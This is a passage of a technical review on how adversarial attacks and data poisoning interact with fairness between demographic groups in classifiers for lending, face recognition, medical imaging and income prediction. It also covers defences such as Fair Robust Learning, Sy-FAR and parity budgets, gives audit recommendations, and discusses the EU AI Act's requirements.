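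| Group A, would repay, refused | 60 | Up | Down | No |
| Group A, would default, approved | 140 | Up | Up | Yes |
| Group A, would default, refused | 260 | Up | Up | Yes |
| Group B, would repay, approved | 56 | Down | Down | Yes |
| Group B, would repay, refused | 24 | Down | Down | Yes |
| Group B, would default, approved | 16 | Down | Up | No |
| Group B, would default, refused | 104 | Down | Up | No |

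Both attacks push people in group A who would default towards approval and people in group B who would repay towards refusal. These people make up 480 of the 1,200 applicants. The fairness attack also corrects some mistakes, because it pushes 60 wrongly refused applicants in group A towards approval and 16 wrongly approved applicants in group B towards refusal.

With a large enough budget, the two attacks have very different results.

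| | Accuracy, each group | Approvals, group A | Approvals, group B | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80% | 68% | 36% | 20 points | 22 points |
| Fairness attack | 60% | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 100 points |
| Ordinary attack | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0 |

Under the fairness attack, the lender approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B, yet its decisions are correct for 60% of applicants in each group. An auditor who checked only accuracy parity would find no gap. The ordinary attack makes every decision wrong, so error rates are the same in both groups and equalized odds is satisfied. Any test of fairness under attack therefore needs to report accuracy and more than one measure of fairness.

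### What the theorems prove

Chai and Wang argue that making a model robust to either kind of attack also helps against the other. This is easy to see when the two attacks push in the same direction, since they are then the same attack. Their theorems cover the cases where the attacks push in opposite directions.

Consider a reliable applicant in group A whom the lender approves. An ordinary attack lowers this person's score, but a fairness attack raises it, so training against fairness attacks offers no direct protection. However, a fairness attack does lower the scores of reliable applicants in group B. If the model barely responds when someone attacks one of them, and it behaves similarly around both people, it cannot respond much to an ordinary attack on the applicant in group A either. The theorem makes this precise:

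change in A's score under an ordinary attack ≤ change in B's score under a fairness attack + Σ √n · α · K · dₜ

Here n is the number of inputs, α is the size of each attack step, and dₜ is the distance between the two people's attacked inputs at step t. The sum covers all steps. The bound uses the approved, reliable member of group B who makes the right-hand side smallest.

K comes from the main assumption, that the gradient of the score is Lipschitz. This means the model's sensitivity to its inputs changes at a rate of at most K from one person to the next. Many common neural networks break this assumption because they are made of linear pieces, and their gradient jumps where two pieces meet.

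The distance term can easily make the bound useless. With 100 inputs, K = 1, steps that add up to 0.1 and two people who stay 0.5 apart, it equals

√100 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

This allows the score to change by half its full range, even if the model is perfectly robust for the person in group B. With 100,000 inputs, as in a small photograph, the same calculation gives about 16. No score can change by more than 1, so at this size the bound is uninformative unless K or the distance is very small.

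Underrepresentation makes close matches harder to find. The loan data contain 540 approved, reliable applicants in group A but only 56 in group B to compare them with. The corresponding bound for people in group B whom the lender correctly refuses depends on matches in group A, which has more candidates. A shortage of data on group B may therefore weaken the guarantee for the majority more than for the minority, provided that group A includes people similar to those in group B.

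The converse theorem, from ordinary robustness to robustness against fairness attacks, is weaker. It covers reliable applicants in group A whom the lender refuses, and bounds only the difference between the change in their loss and the change in a similar group B applicant's loss. The bound is also loose for anyone the model refuses confidently, because it divides by that person's low score. Chai and Wang point out that adversarial training reduces part of the bound, but a smaller upper bound does not prove that the actual difference is smaller, so support for this direction depends more on experiments.

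### Evidence that one kind of robustness helps the other

Chai and Wang found that adversarial training against ordinary attacks also protected against fairness attacks. It slowed the growth of the gaps between groups as the attacker's budget increased. Adding a fairness method slowed the growth further, though fairness methods alone gave no protection.

They also tested the reverse on Adult Income, where a model trained against fairness attacks kept much more of its accuracy under ordinary attacks than an undefended model did. An undefended model is a weak baseline, so this comparison does not show whether fairness attacks are as useful in training as ordinary ones.

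*On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues, 2025) again concludes that making either fairness or accuracy more robust to attack also makes the other more robust. Its more modest practical lesson is that, with minor adjustments, techniques that keep a model accurate under attack can also help keep it fair.

Rivas and Frank provide some independent support from census records. They attacked their models' accuracy, with a nominal budget of 0.3, and measured how much the demographic parity gap between men and women grew as a side effect. Adversarial training removed 85.7% of this growth in the simpler model and 89.5% in the neural network. These results describe fairness under ordinary attacks, and an attack designed to widen the gap might have done more damage.

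*Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals* (2024) ranks seven models by how well they withstand attacks on accuracy and, separately, attacks on individual fairness. The difference between the two rankings looks fairly mild, although the paper describes it as substantial. No model moves by more than two places, and the rank correlation is 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A developer could use one ranking as a rough guide to the other, but would still have to test both.

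There is reasonable evidence that adversarial training can protect fairness under attack. The evidence is weaker for the general claim that each kind of robustness helps the other, because the theorems assume that both groups contain similar people and most of the direct experiments come from one research team.

### Fair before an attack and fair during one

These results may seem to contradict Tran and colleagues, who found that fairness constraints can make models easier to attack. But a fairness constraint usually reduces the gap on unchanged inputs, while Chai and Wang study the gap under attack. They connect the two with an inequality:

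gap under attack ≤ gap on unchanged inputs + average change in group A's scores + average change in group B's scores

A fairness constraint reduces the first term on the right, and adversarial training reduces the other two. Tran and colleagues' finding suggests that reducing the first term can increase the other two, because the constraint may move the decision boundary closer to the data.

For yes-or-no decisions, the gap in approval rates that an attacker can create between groups A and B depends on how many people are near the decision boundary. If group A's original approval rate is at least as high as group B's, the largest possible gap is the original gap plus the share of group A whose refusals can be reversed, plus the share of group B whose approvals can be reversed. This table compares two hypothetical lenders.

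| | Approvals before attack, A and B | Reversible refusals in A | Reversible approvals in B | Approvals under attack, A and B | Gap before | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | 50% and 50% | 20% | 20% | 70% and 30% | 0 | 40 points |
| Second lender | 55% and 45% | 5% | 5% | 60% and 40% | 10 points | 20 points |

The first lender satisfies demographic parity, but an attacker can create a gap there twice as large as at the second lender. A fairness constraint that turned the second lender into the first would make decisions fairer in normal use and less fair under attack. Which lender is preferable depends on how likely an attack is.

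To contradict Chai and Wang, a result would have to show that adversarial training widens the gap under fairness attacks. This could happen if the training widened the gap on unchanged inputs by more than it reduced the number of reversible decisions. In Rivas and Frank's simpler census model, for example, adversarial training seemed to widen the equal opportunity gap on unchanged records.

### Poisoning aimed at groups

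An attacker who can corrupt the training data can build a gap between groups into the model, without needing access to people's inputs later. Because the gap appears in normal use, on unaltered inputs, making the model robust to small input changes does not remove it. An attacker may not need to create a gap at all. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes attacks that exploit biases already in a finished model, without access to its training data or internals.

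*On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition* (2023) tested poisoning on networks that classify whether a face is attractive, smiling or young. The attacker knew everything about the network and its training, and altered 5% of the training images. The altered images still looked normal and kept their correct labels. The training and test sets were initially balanced. This table shows the demographic parity difference between men and women for one network design under one of two versions of the attack.

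| Task and dataset | Clean training data | 5% poisoned | Twice as many poisoned images | Twice as many, with a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness, CelebA | 1.6 points | 52.6 | 44.0 | 20.5 |
| Smiling, CelebA | 2.0 points | 15.2 | 12.8 | 6.3 |
| Age, CelebA | 5.1 points | 42.7 | 32.8 | 16.1 |
| Age, FairFace | 5.2 points | 28.9 | 31.7 | 14.1 |

The attack did the least damage on smiling, the easiest of these tasks. It also lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each label) from 76.1% to 64.8% on attractiveness, a drop a developer might well notice, but only from 92.0% to 89.5% on smiling. Doubling the number of poisoned images weakened the attack on three of the four tasks, so the exact figures may vary a good deal between training runs.

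The defence trains the network on images perturbed to make it as unfair as possible, and gives each group equal weight. It roughly halved the gaps between groups, but they remained much larger than before the attack. This is some evidence that training against fairness attacks also helps when the training data itself is corrupted.

An attack on a medical model can be harder to notice when it targets one group. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) used 26,684 chest X-rays to study models that detect signs of pneumonia. They simulated an attacker who falsely labelled some patients in a chosen group as "no finding". The resulting models missed more pneumonia in that group.

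Each group's vulnerability score measures how quickly its rate of missed pneumonia diverged from the overall rate as the number of false labels rose. The scores were 3.91 for women and 3.59 for men. Among age groups, people under 20 were the most vulnerable, at 3.85, and those aged 40 to 60 were the least, at 0.94.

Much of the bias carried over to X-rays from two other collections. When the attack targeted women, for instance, the score for women was 3.18 on one collection and 3.12 on the other. The attack on people under 20 did not carry over, but neither collection included children.

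Targeting was less precise for small groups. An attack aimed at female patients under 20 affected male patients of the same age more than its intended targets. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that their score can be wrong for groups with few patients, so they left people over 80 out of their main results.

These attacks have been called undetectable because they hardly changed the models' overall performance. That description is most plausible when the targeted group is small. Suppose a model misses 20% of pneumonia cases, and an attack raises this to 80% in one group. If that group has 5% of the cases, the overall rate rises from 20% to 23%, which could pass for ordinary variation. If the group has half the cases, the overall rate rises to 50%. Underrepresentation therefore helps an attacker hide the harm, but a hospital that measured missed cases separately for each group could still find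 it.

### Predictions that depend on a few records

Predictions for some groups also depend more heavily on a few training records. In *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) looked for predictions that would stay the same even if some of the training labels were wrong because of prejudice, accident or poisoning. A decision tree sorts people into branches with simple questions, then predicts the most common label in each branch.

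Suppose a decision tree predicts reoffending and one of its branches contains 1,000 people. If 600 of them reoffended, someone would have to change more than 100 labels to reverse the prediction, but only 11 if 510 reoffended. This margin, counted in training records, plays the same role as an input's distance from the decision boundary.

Changing labels can also change the tests in the tree, and there are too many possible sets of changes to check one by one. Meyer and colleagues instead calculated ranges that cover all of them at once. For trees trained on COMPAS, which records whether American defendants reoffended within two years, they tried to certify that each prediction would stay the same under any change to 0.4% of the labels, or about 18 of the 4,629 training records. They succeeded for 50.4% of white women, 38.8% of white men and none of the Black people in the test data.

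A prediction without a certificate may still be stable, because the ranges are wider than necessary. But Meyer and colleagues also found more reversed predictions for Black people when they changed labels at random, so the method is probably not the only cause of the gap. The gap exists partly because the tree's best question was worse at separating people who reoffended from people who didn't among Black people than among white women.

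The result depends heavily on which labels might be wrong. If the only suspect labels are those of white people recorded as not reoffending, the differences between groups almost disappear, and Black men have the most stable predictions. The gaps were also much smaller on Adult Income, where the rate for Black men was about 5% lower than for other groups. These trees were very simple, and the COMPAS tree was only 64% accurate, so the figures are weak evidence of how unstable a neural network's predictions would be.

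Chang and colleagues found that enforcing equalized odds can make poisoning more damaging, but fairness constraints may not always have this effect. Agarwal et al. (2025), in *Optimal Fair Learning Robust to Adversarial Distribution Shift*, prove a robustness result for classifiers that satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity and may make some decisions at random. The best such classifier needs to randomize its decision for at most one data point.

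### Fairness scores as a target

A defence that relies on fairness scores gives an attacker something new to manipulate. For example, several banks might train a model together without sharing customers' records. Each bank trains the model on its own data and sends its changes to a central server, which averages them. A dishonest bank can send changes that widen the gap between groups but keep accuracy normal, so a server that checks only accuracy will miss them.

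FairFed gives less weight to participants whose fairness scores are far from the average. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) proves that a biased participant can keep or even gain influence under this rule by matching the average. In the paper's tests, however, the attacker gained very little. It matched the average on only one of three datasets, where its weight rose from 34.2% to 34.9%. The honest participants there were almost perfectly fair, so the attacker had to give up about four-fifths of the bias it could otherwise have produced to match them.

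Trivedi and colleagues propose a rule that uses each participant's own score:

weight = (η − F) / sum of (η − F) over all participants

F is the participant's equal opportunity difference, from 0 to 1, and η is a number slightly above 1. With η = 1.01, a participant with F = 0.85 gets a weight of 9%, and two others with F = 0.22 get 45% each. More biased participants always have less influence, but no participant's weight falls to zero, so the model can still learn from every participant's customers.

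In tests on Taiwanese credit records where the attack lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, this rule cut the attacker's weight from an equal share of 33.3% to between 15.2% and 26.8%. On Adult Income, it gave attackers slightly more than an equal share unless the attack was strong, because the honest participants were already so unfair that the attacker did not stand out. Reducing an attacker's weight also did not reliably make the other participants' models fairer.

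The rule assumes that participants report their scores honestly, which an attacker is unlikely to do. Even honest scores can mislead the server. Suppose one bank approves all 100 of its reliable applicants, 99 from group A and one from group B, and another refuses all 100 of its reliable applicants, one from group A and 99 from group B. Each bank treats its two groups equally and reports a score of zero. Across both banks, 99% of reliable applicants from group A get a loan, compared with 1% from group B.

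## Training and testing for both

Developers who want a model to be both robust and fair must decide what to equalize. Most published methods are designed to equalize accuracy under attack between output classes, such as cats and cars. Some work on face recognition treats each person as a class, and a smaller number of studies equalize decisions between groups such as men and women. A method that achieves one of these goals may do little for the others.

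### Fair Robust Learning

Xu and colleagues designed Fair Robust Learning (FRL) to repair the class gaps they had found on CIFAR-10. It minimizes average robust error, on the condition that no class's natural error or boundary error exceeds the average by more than a tolerance τ, which they set at 5% or 7%. It works like this:

1. Start with an adversarially trained model and give every class an extra weight of zero.
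2. Measure each class's natural and boundary error on 300 held-out images per class.
3. Raise the weight of any class whose error is too far above the average.
4. Continue adversarial training with the new weights.
5. Return to step 2 until every class is within the tolerance.

For class i, the update in the third step is

weightᵢ ← weightᵢ + α · (errorᵢ − average error − τ)

where α controls the speed of the change. Each class has separate weights for natural and boundary error, because the two don't respond in the same way. When Xu and colleagues gave more weight to the boundary error of deer, that error fell but the natural error of deer rose, so the class gained little robustness overall. Training with a larger perturbation budget for deer reduced boundary error without this side effect. FRL can therefore also enlarge the training budget of a vulnerable class, up to 16/255.

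This table shows accuracy before and after FRL with a 5% tolerance. The attack is PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Data and training | Unchanged images, average | Unchanged images, worst class | Under attack, average | Under attack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (robust setting) | 80.4% | 60.9% | 50.7% | 22.4% |
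| CIFAR-10, FRL with weights only | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10, FRL with budgets only | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| CIFAR-10, FRL with both | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |
| House numbers, adversarial training | 90.6% | 80.2% | 53.6% | 26.3% |
| House numbers, FRL with both | 92.3% | 87.2% | 56.1% | 36.0% |

With both changes, FRL raised the worst class's accuracy under attack by 13.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and also raised the average. But a developer who looked only at the average would choose TRADES, which leaves the worst class 8 points less accurate under attack than FRL does.

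On unchanged CIFAR-10 images, the worst class gained at least 7 points while the average fell by 1.5, so the other nine classes must have lost an average of at least 2.4 points. On the house-number images, every figure in the table improved, so narrowing a gap between classes does not always require a loss elsewhere.

FRL did not reach its target on the test images. With both changes, the worst class's natural error on CIFAR-10 was still 9.8 points above the average, and its boundary error was 8.8 points above. A 5% tolerance is also hard to check with 300 images, because a measured error rate near 45% has a standard error of about 3 points. If a developer applied FRL to groups of people and had only 30 held-out records for an underrepresented group, the same error rate would have a standard error of about 9 points. Much of what FRL corrected could then be noise.

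### Later methods for output classes

Many later methods adjust the same two settings, the weight of each class and the strength of the attacks used to train on it. *DAFA* (2024) adjusts both. In tests on CIFAR-10, it raised the worst class's robust accuracy by more than 9 points over TRADES, while the average stayed close to its original level.

Others use distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to do well even if the mix of data changes in an unfavourable way. If L_c is the loss on class c under attack and w_c is that class's weight, training solves

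minimize over θ: max Σ w_c · L_c(θ), over all allowed weights w

Suppose three classes have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2. With equal weights, the average loss is 0.6. If no class can have a weight above one half, the weights that give the highest average loss put half on each of the two classes with the highest losses, and training has to reduce an average of 0.8. Without a limit, all the weight would go to the class with the highest loss, and training would ignore the others until one of them had the highest loss.

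*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) introduces FAAL, a method that applies this idea to gaps between classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) develops the idea further and reports higher worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 than every competing method under all three attacks tested. Other methods did better on some measures; TRADES, for example, had the highest average accuracy under attack on two of the other datasets.

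Developers who need a small model, perhaps for a phone, often train it to copy a larger one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *FERD* that small models copied the larger model's robustness pattern but with wider gaps between classes, at least when the original training data were unavailable and the developer had to generate substitutes. Their remedy generates more images of the weak classes, but its gain against one attack can be a poor guide to its gain against another. On CIFAR-10, it improved the worst class's accuracy over earlier methods by 15.1% under the single-step fast gradient sign method, but by only 2.7% under PGD and 6.4% under AutoAttack.

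The choice of fairness score also matters, because some scores can improve while every class becomes easier to attack. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports the normalized standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of the classes' robust accuracies divided by their average. Lower is meant to be better. If two classes have robust accuracies of 60% and 20%, the score is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.50. If those accuracies fall to 50% and 18%, the score improves to 16 ÷ 34 = 0.47. The paper also reports worst-class accuracy, which would show a drop from 20% to 18% in this example.

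All of these results concern classes. A developer could replace the class weights with group weights, but would need to know which group each training example belongs to. Shah and colleagues mention GroupDRO, which optimizes for the group with the worst performance in this way, though it is meant to correct ordinary errors on minority groups. They also point out that the main methods for closing class gaps all work during training, so these methods are little help to someone who has bought a finished model.

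### Symmetry in face recognition

Najjar and colleagues argue that equal robustness is the wrong goal for face recognition. Suppose a system recognizes two sisters and eight unrelated people. An attacker will usually find it easier to make one sister pass for the other than for a stranger. Requiring the same accuracy under attack for everyone could make the eight unrelated people easier to attack without helping the sisters.

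Their method, Sy-FAR, aims for symmetry instead. If attacked photographs of person A pass for person B 20% of the time, then attacked photographs of B should pass for A about 20% of the time too. The reasoning is that A resembles B exactly as much as B resembles A, so a large difference between the two rates probably comes from the model. Sy-FAR adds a penalty to adversarial training for each pair of people:

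penalty = |a − b| · (a + b) / (a + b + c)

Here a and b are the rates at which the model mistakes each of two people for the other, and c is a small constant. The penalty is close to the difference between a and b when the model often confuses the two people, and much smaller than that difference when it rarely does, so a single mistake has little effect.

Najjar and colleagues tested Sy-FAR on about 300 photographs of each of ten celebrities, five men and five women. In a second version, they replaced two of the women with the sisters Dakota and Elle Fanning. The attacker had full access to the model and digitally added printed-style eyeglasses to the photographs. The eyeglasses are visible, so the results do not directly concern imperceptible changes. SpecNorm and FAAL are earlier methods meant to protect the worst class.

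| Training | Ten celebrities, average under attack | Ten celebrities, worst-off person | With sisters, average under attack | With sisters, worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 58.3% | 2.5% | 68.6% | 28.7% |
| FAAL | 71.3% | 40.2% | 70.7% | 0.8% |
| SpecNorm | 86.4% | 66.3% | 73.5% | 14.1% |
| Sy-FAR | 89.4% | 70.7% | 78.2% | 48.9% |

The results with the sisters support the argument against perfect equality. FAAL and SpecNorm left the worst-off person easier to attack than ordinary adversarial training did, while Sy-FAR made that person considerably harder to attack. FAAL also reduced accuracy on unchanged photographs from 95.4% to 88.2%, whereas Sy-FAR left it about the same. With a different network design and no sisters, however, Sy-FAR raised the worst-off person's accuracy under attack only from 32.3% to 33.7%.

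Sy-FAR also spread the risk of impersonation more evenly. With FAAL, an average of 53% of all mistakes in the version with the sisters identified the attacker as the same person. With Sy-FAR, the largest share for any one person was 20%.

The classes here are individual people, but Najjar and colleagues also prove a result about groups. If confusion is symmetric for every pair of people, the average rate of confusion between any two groups is the same in both directions. The proof adds up the pairs. Because the result holds for any two groups, the developer does not have to list the groups in advance.

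This is weaker than equal robustness between groups. Suppose a system is trained to recognize two sisters and one man. Under attack, photographs of each sister are misidentified as the other 40% of the time, and the man is never confused with either sister. The confusion is symmetric for every pair, so the theorem holds, but accuracy under attack is 60% for the women and 100% for the man.

In the experiment with the sisters, the gap between men and women shrank to 4 percentage points with Sy-FAR, compared with 8 with adversarial training, 32 with SpecNorm and 36 with FAAL. That is encouraging, but there were only five people of each sex, so one person can change a group's average a great deal. The experiment also does not test the effect of underrepresentation, because everyone had a similar number of photographs.

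### A parity budget for men and women

Rivas and Frank provide the most detailed test of combined training for groups of people. They trained a simple linear model and a small neural network on Adult Income, using 45,222 records in all. Neither model received a person's sex as an input.

The attacker could alter age, years of education, weekly working hours, capital gains, capital losses and the statistical weight the census assigns to each record. The largest limit, ε = 0.3 standard deviations, allows simultaneous changes of roughly four years in age and three and a half hours in the working week.

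To ordinary adversarial training, Rivas and Frank added a limit on the gap between men and women:

(average predicted probability for men − average for women)² ≤ τ

They measured this gap on attacked training records. With τ = 0.015, the two averages can differ by up to √0.015, or 12.2 percentage points. As in FRL, a weight on the gap rises after each round in which the model exceeds the limit. They kept the version with the lowest loss under attack among those that met the limit on held-out records.

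The table gives averages over three training runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else. The parity gap is the share of men the model predicts to be high earners minus the same share for women.

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, unchanged | Balanced accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Parity gap, unchanged | Parity gap, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
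| Linear, ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 19.0 points | 23.9 points |
| Linear, adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 18.5 points | 19.2 points |
| Linear, adversarial with parity budget | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Network, ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 points | 24.2 points |
| Network, adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 points | 18.9 points |
| Network, adversarial with parity budget | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 points | 9.6 points |

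Adversarial training removed most of the parity gap's growth under attack (85.7% in the linear model and 89.5% in the network) but barely changed the gap on unaltered records.

The parity budget then cut the gap under attack by 52.2% in the linear model and 49.2% in the network. It also lowered balanced accuracy under attack by 4.6 and 3.1 points, respectively, but both models were still more accurate than the ones with ordinary training.

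A stricter budget reduced accuracy far more. With τ = 0.005, the linear model's parity gap under attack fell to 0.25 points, but its balanced accuracy was 59.0%. This was lower than the undefended model's and not far above the 50% that a model would score by giving everyone the same answer.

The budget also changed which sex had the higher true positive rate. Without it, the linear model recognized 57.6% of high-earning men and 40.2% of high-earning women on unchanged records. With τ = 0.015, the rates were 41.8% and 44.8%. According to Rivas and Frank, this reversal happens exactly when the women's rate rises, relative to the men's, by more than the original gap. This relative rise was 20.3 points in the linear model, where the original gap was 17.3 points, and 17.4 points in the network, where the gap was 8.7.

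The reversal is fairly convincing for the network, where it appeared in all three runs under the strongest attack. In the linear model, one of three runs still favoured men. With the strictest budget, however, women's average true positive rate under attack was about 20 points higher than men's in both models. A developer who checked only the parity gap would have counted this result as a success.

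The choice of demographic parity causes part of the difficulty. Rivas and Frank's rates imply that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women were high earners. A model that predicted everyone's income perfectly would therefore have a parity gap of about 20 points, slightly more than the ordinary models had. Halving that gap means accepting some wrong income predictions, which makes sense only if the goal is to stop past differences in pay from determining future decisions.

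The experiment has other limits. Three runs are too few to determine exactly which budget reverses the true positive rates. The attacks changed only six features and could create inconsistent records, for example by changing the number of years of education but not the qualification. The attack used in training was also weak, reaching only a third of its nominal budget. A stronger one might have produced more robust models and affected the gaps differently. The experiment did not test the parity budget on its own, so it cannot separate the losses caused by fairness from those caused by combining fairness with robustness.

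### Who gains when the gap closes

A gap can shrink because the worse-off group does better or because the better-off group does worse. Rivas and Frank's parity gap shrank mostly because men received fewer positive predictions. In the linear model, the share of men predicted to be high earners fell by 8.4 points, while the share of women rose by 0.95 points, so the increase for women accounted for only about a tenth of the reduction in the gap. In the network, it accounted for about a fifth.

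The true positive rates (the shares of high earners whom each model recognized) show that women gained something, so this is not pure levelling down.

| Model and condition | Men, ordinary | Men, adversarial | Men, with parity budget | Women, ordinary | Women, adversarial | Women, with parity budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, unchanged | 61.6% | 57.6% | 41.8% | 49.4% | 40.2% | 44.8% |
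| Linear, ε = 0.3 | 49.2% | 54.9% | 39.5% | 35.2% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Network, unchanged | 65.2% | 63.5% | 52.3% | 57.2% | 54.7% | 61.0% |
| Network, ε = 0.3 | 50.3% | 59.3% | 47.6% | 43.8% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

Adding the parity budget to adversarial training helped high-earning women in every row, and hurt high-earning men more. If a lender used the linear model to approve loans, adding the budget would lead it to approve 46 more women and 158 fewer men out of 1,000 high earners of each sex, on unchanged records.

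Compared with ordinary training, however, the linear model with both methods recognized fewer high earners of both sexes on unchanged records. Adversarial training had lowered the recognition rate for women by 9.2 points, and the parity budget restored only half of that. The gap between the sexes closed because the rate fell more for men. In the network, the rate for women was 3.8 points higher than with ordinary training, even without an attack.

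When the models were attacked, women gained 7.0 points from the combination in the linear model and 13.5 in the network. Whether the combination helps women therefore depends on the model and on how often anyone attacks it. The combination never helped high-earning men compared with ordinary training, although adversarial training alone helped men when the models were attacked.

Some of the men's losses helped accuracy. In the linear model, the budget also cut men's false positive rate from about 9.9% to 4.9% (calculated from the published rates). A bank would probably welcome that change, though someone who wanted the loan might not.

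A developer could try to close the gap by helping women only. Under demographic parity, that would have meant predicting that nearly 16% of women were high earners, when only 11% were. Equal opportunity is easier to reach this way, because the developer can lower the threshold for women until the model identifies the same share of high earners among women as among men. Men's results would not change, but the model would misclassify more lower-earning women as high earners. The law also may not allow separate thresholds for men and women.

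### What an audit should report

Overall figures can hide for which people a model is easiest to attack. In Rivas and Frank's ordinary linear model, an attacker could reverse a much larger share of the correct answers about men than about women. The last two rows of this table, calculated from their published rates, split those answers by income.

| Correct answers that the attack reversed, ε = 0.3 | Men | Women |
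|---|---|---|
| All | 19% | 6% |
| People who were not high earners | 18% | 5% |
| High earners | 20% | 29% |

Women as a whole seem well protected because most are not high earners, and the model scores most of those women far below the threshold. High-earning women, who deserve a positive decision, are the easiest to attack. An audit that reported only one robustness figure for each sex would wrongly suggest that these women are well protected.

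To show that a system is both fair and robust, an audit should therefore report:

- the decision threshold in use, and the number of people tested in each group, split by correct answer;
- false positive and false negative rates for each group on unchanged inputs;
- the same rates under attack at several budgets, with a description of what the attacker can change and knows about the model;
- all of these rates for the system it replaces, so that readers can see who gained and who lost.

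Tests have to use the same threshold as the system in daily use. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the police search software had no false positives at a threshold of 0.90 but large differences between groups at lower settings. Changing the threshold also changes whose scores are close to it, so robustness results from one setting may not apply to another.

The attacks have to be made against the current model. Rivas and Frank trained a version of the network on a fixed set of altered records made by attacking an older model. Its balanced accuracy was 78.6% on unchanged records, slightly better than the ordinary network's, but fell to 4.5% when they attacked the finished model. An auditor who reused stored attacked records could easily miss such a weakness. Including attacks designed to widen the gap between groups would also be sensible, since an attack on accuracy may not find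 the worst case for fairness.

An auditor needs to sample more people from an underrepresented group than a random draw would provide. Measuring an error rate of about 10% to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, takes around 384 people. If the group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample would need about 19,000 people to include that many of its members, and more if the auditor also measures the error rate separately for each correct answer. Recruiting directly from the group costs much less.

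### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act covers the two problems in separate articles. Neither article applies yet to the high-risk systems it regulates, which include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and law enforcement.

Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to look for biases in their data that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and correct them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system is for. This requirement relates to underrepresentation, but balanced data do not guarantee equal error rates, and Article 10 does not set a maximum gap in error rates between groups.

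Checking for such gaps often requires sensitive information such as ethnicity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the rules on this into a new Article 4a. Developers may use sensitive data to find and correct bias if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems and to makers of other AI systems, but it does not require them to look for bias.

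The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used. Developers must also take steps against adversarial examples and poisoned training data, where appropriate. The article does not specify a perturbation budget, an attack to test against or a pass mark, and it does not require results by group. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which developers tested the system, which can include its resistance to attack. They must also report performance on specific groups when appropriate, but the article does not explicitly require each group's performance under attack.

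Under the July amendment, a high-risk system covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, can also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the relevant conditions in that Act. The technical standards will probably determine whether this involves any serious test against adversarial examples. Their late arrival was one reason for delaying the rules.

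The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, credit and policing. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Even then, a developer could report good average accuracy, document a search for bias on unchanged data and show reasonable overall resistance to attack without measuring whether one group is easier to attack. Articles 10, 13 and 15 do not explicitly require that measurement. Regulators could ask for it through the standards and benchmarks the Commission must encourage under Article 15.
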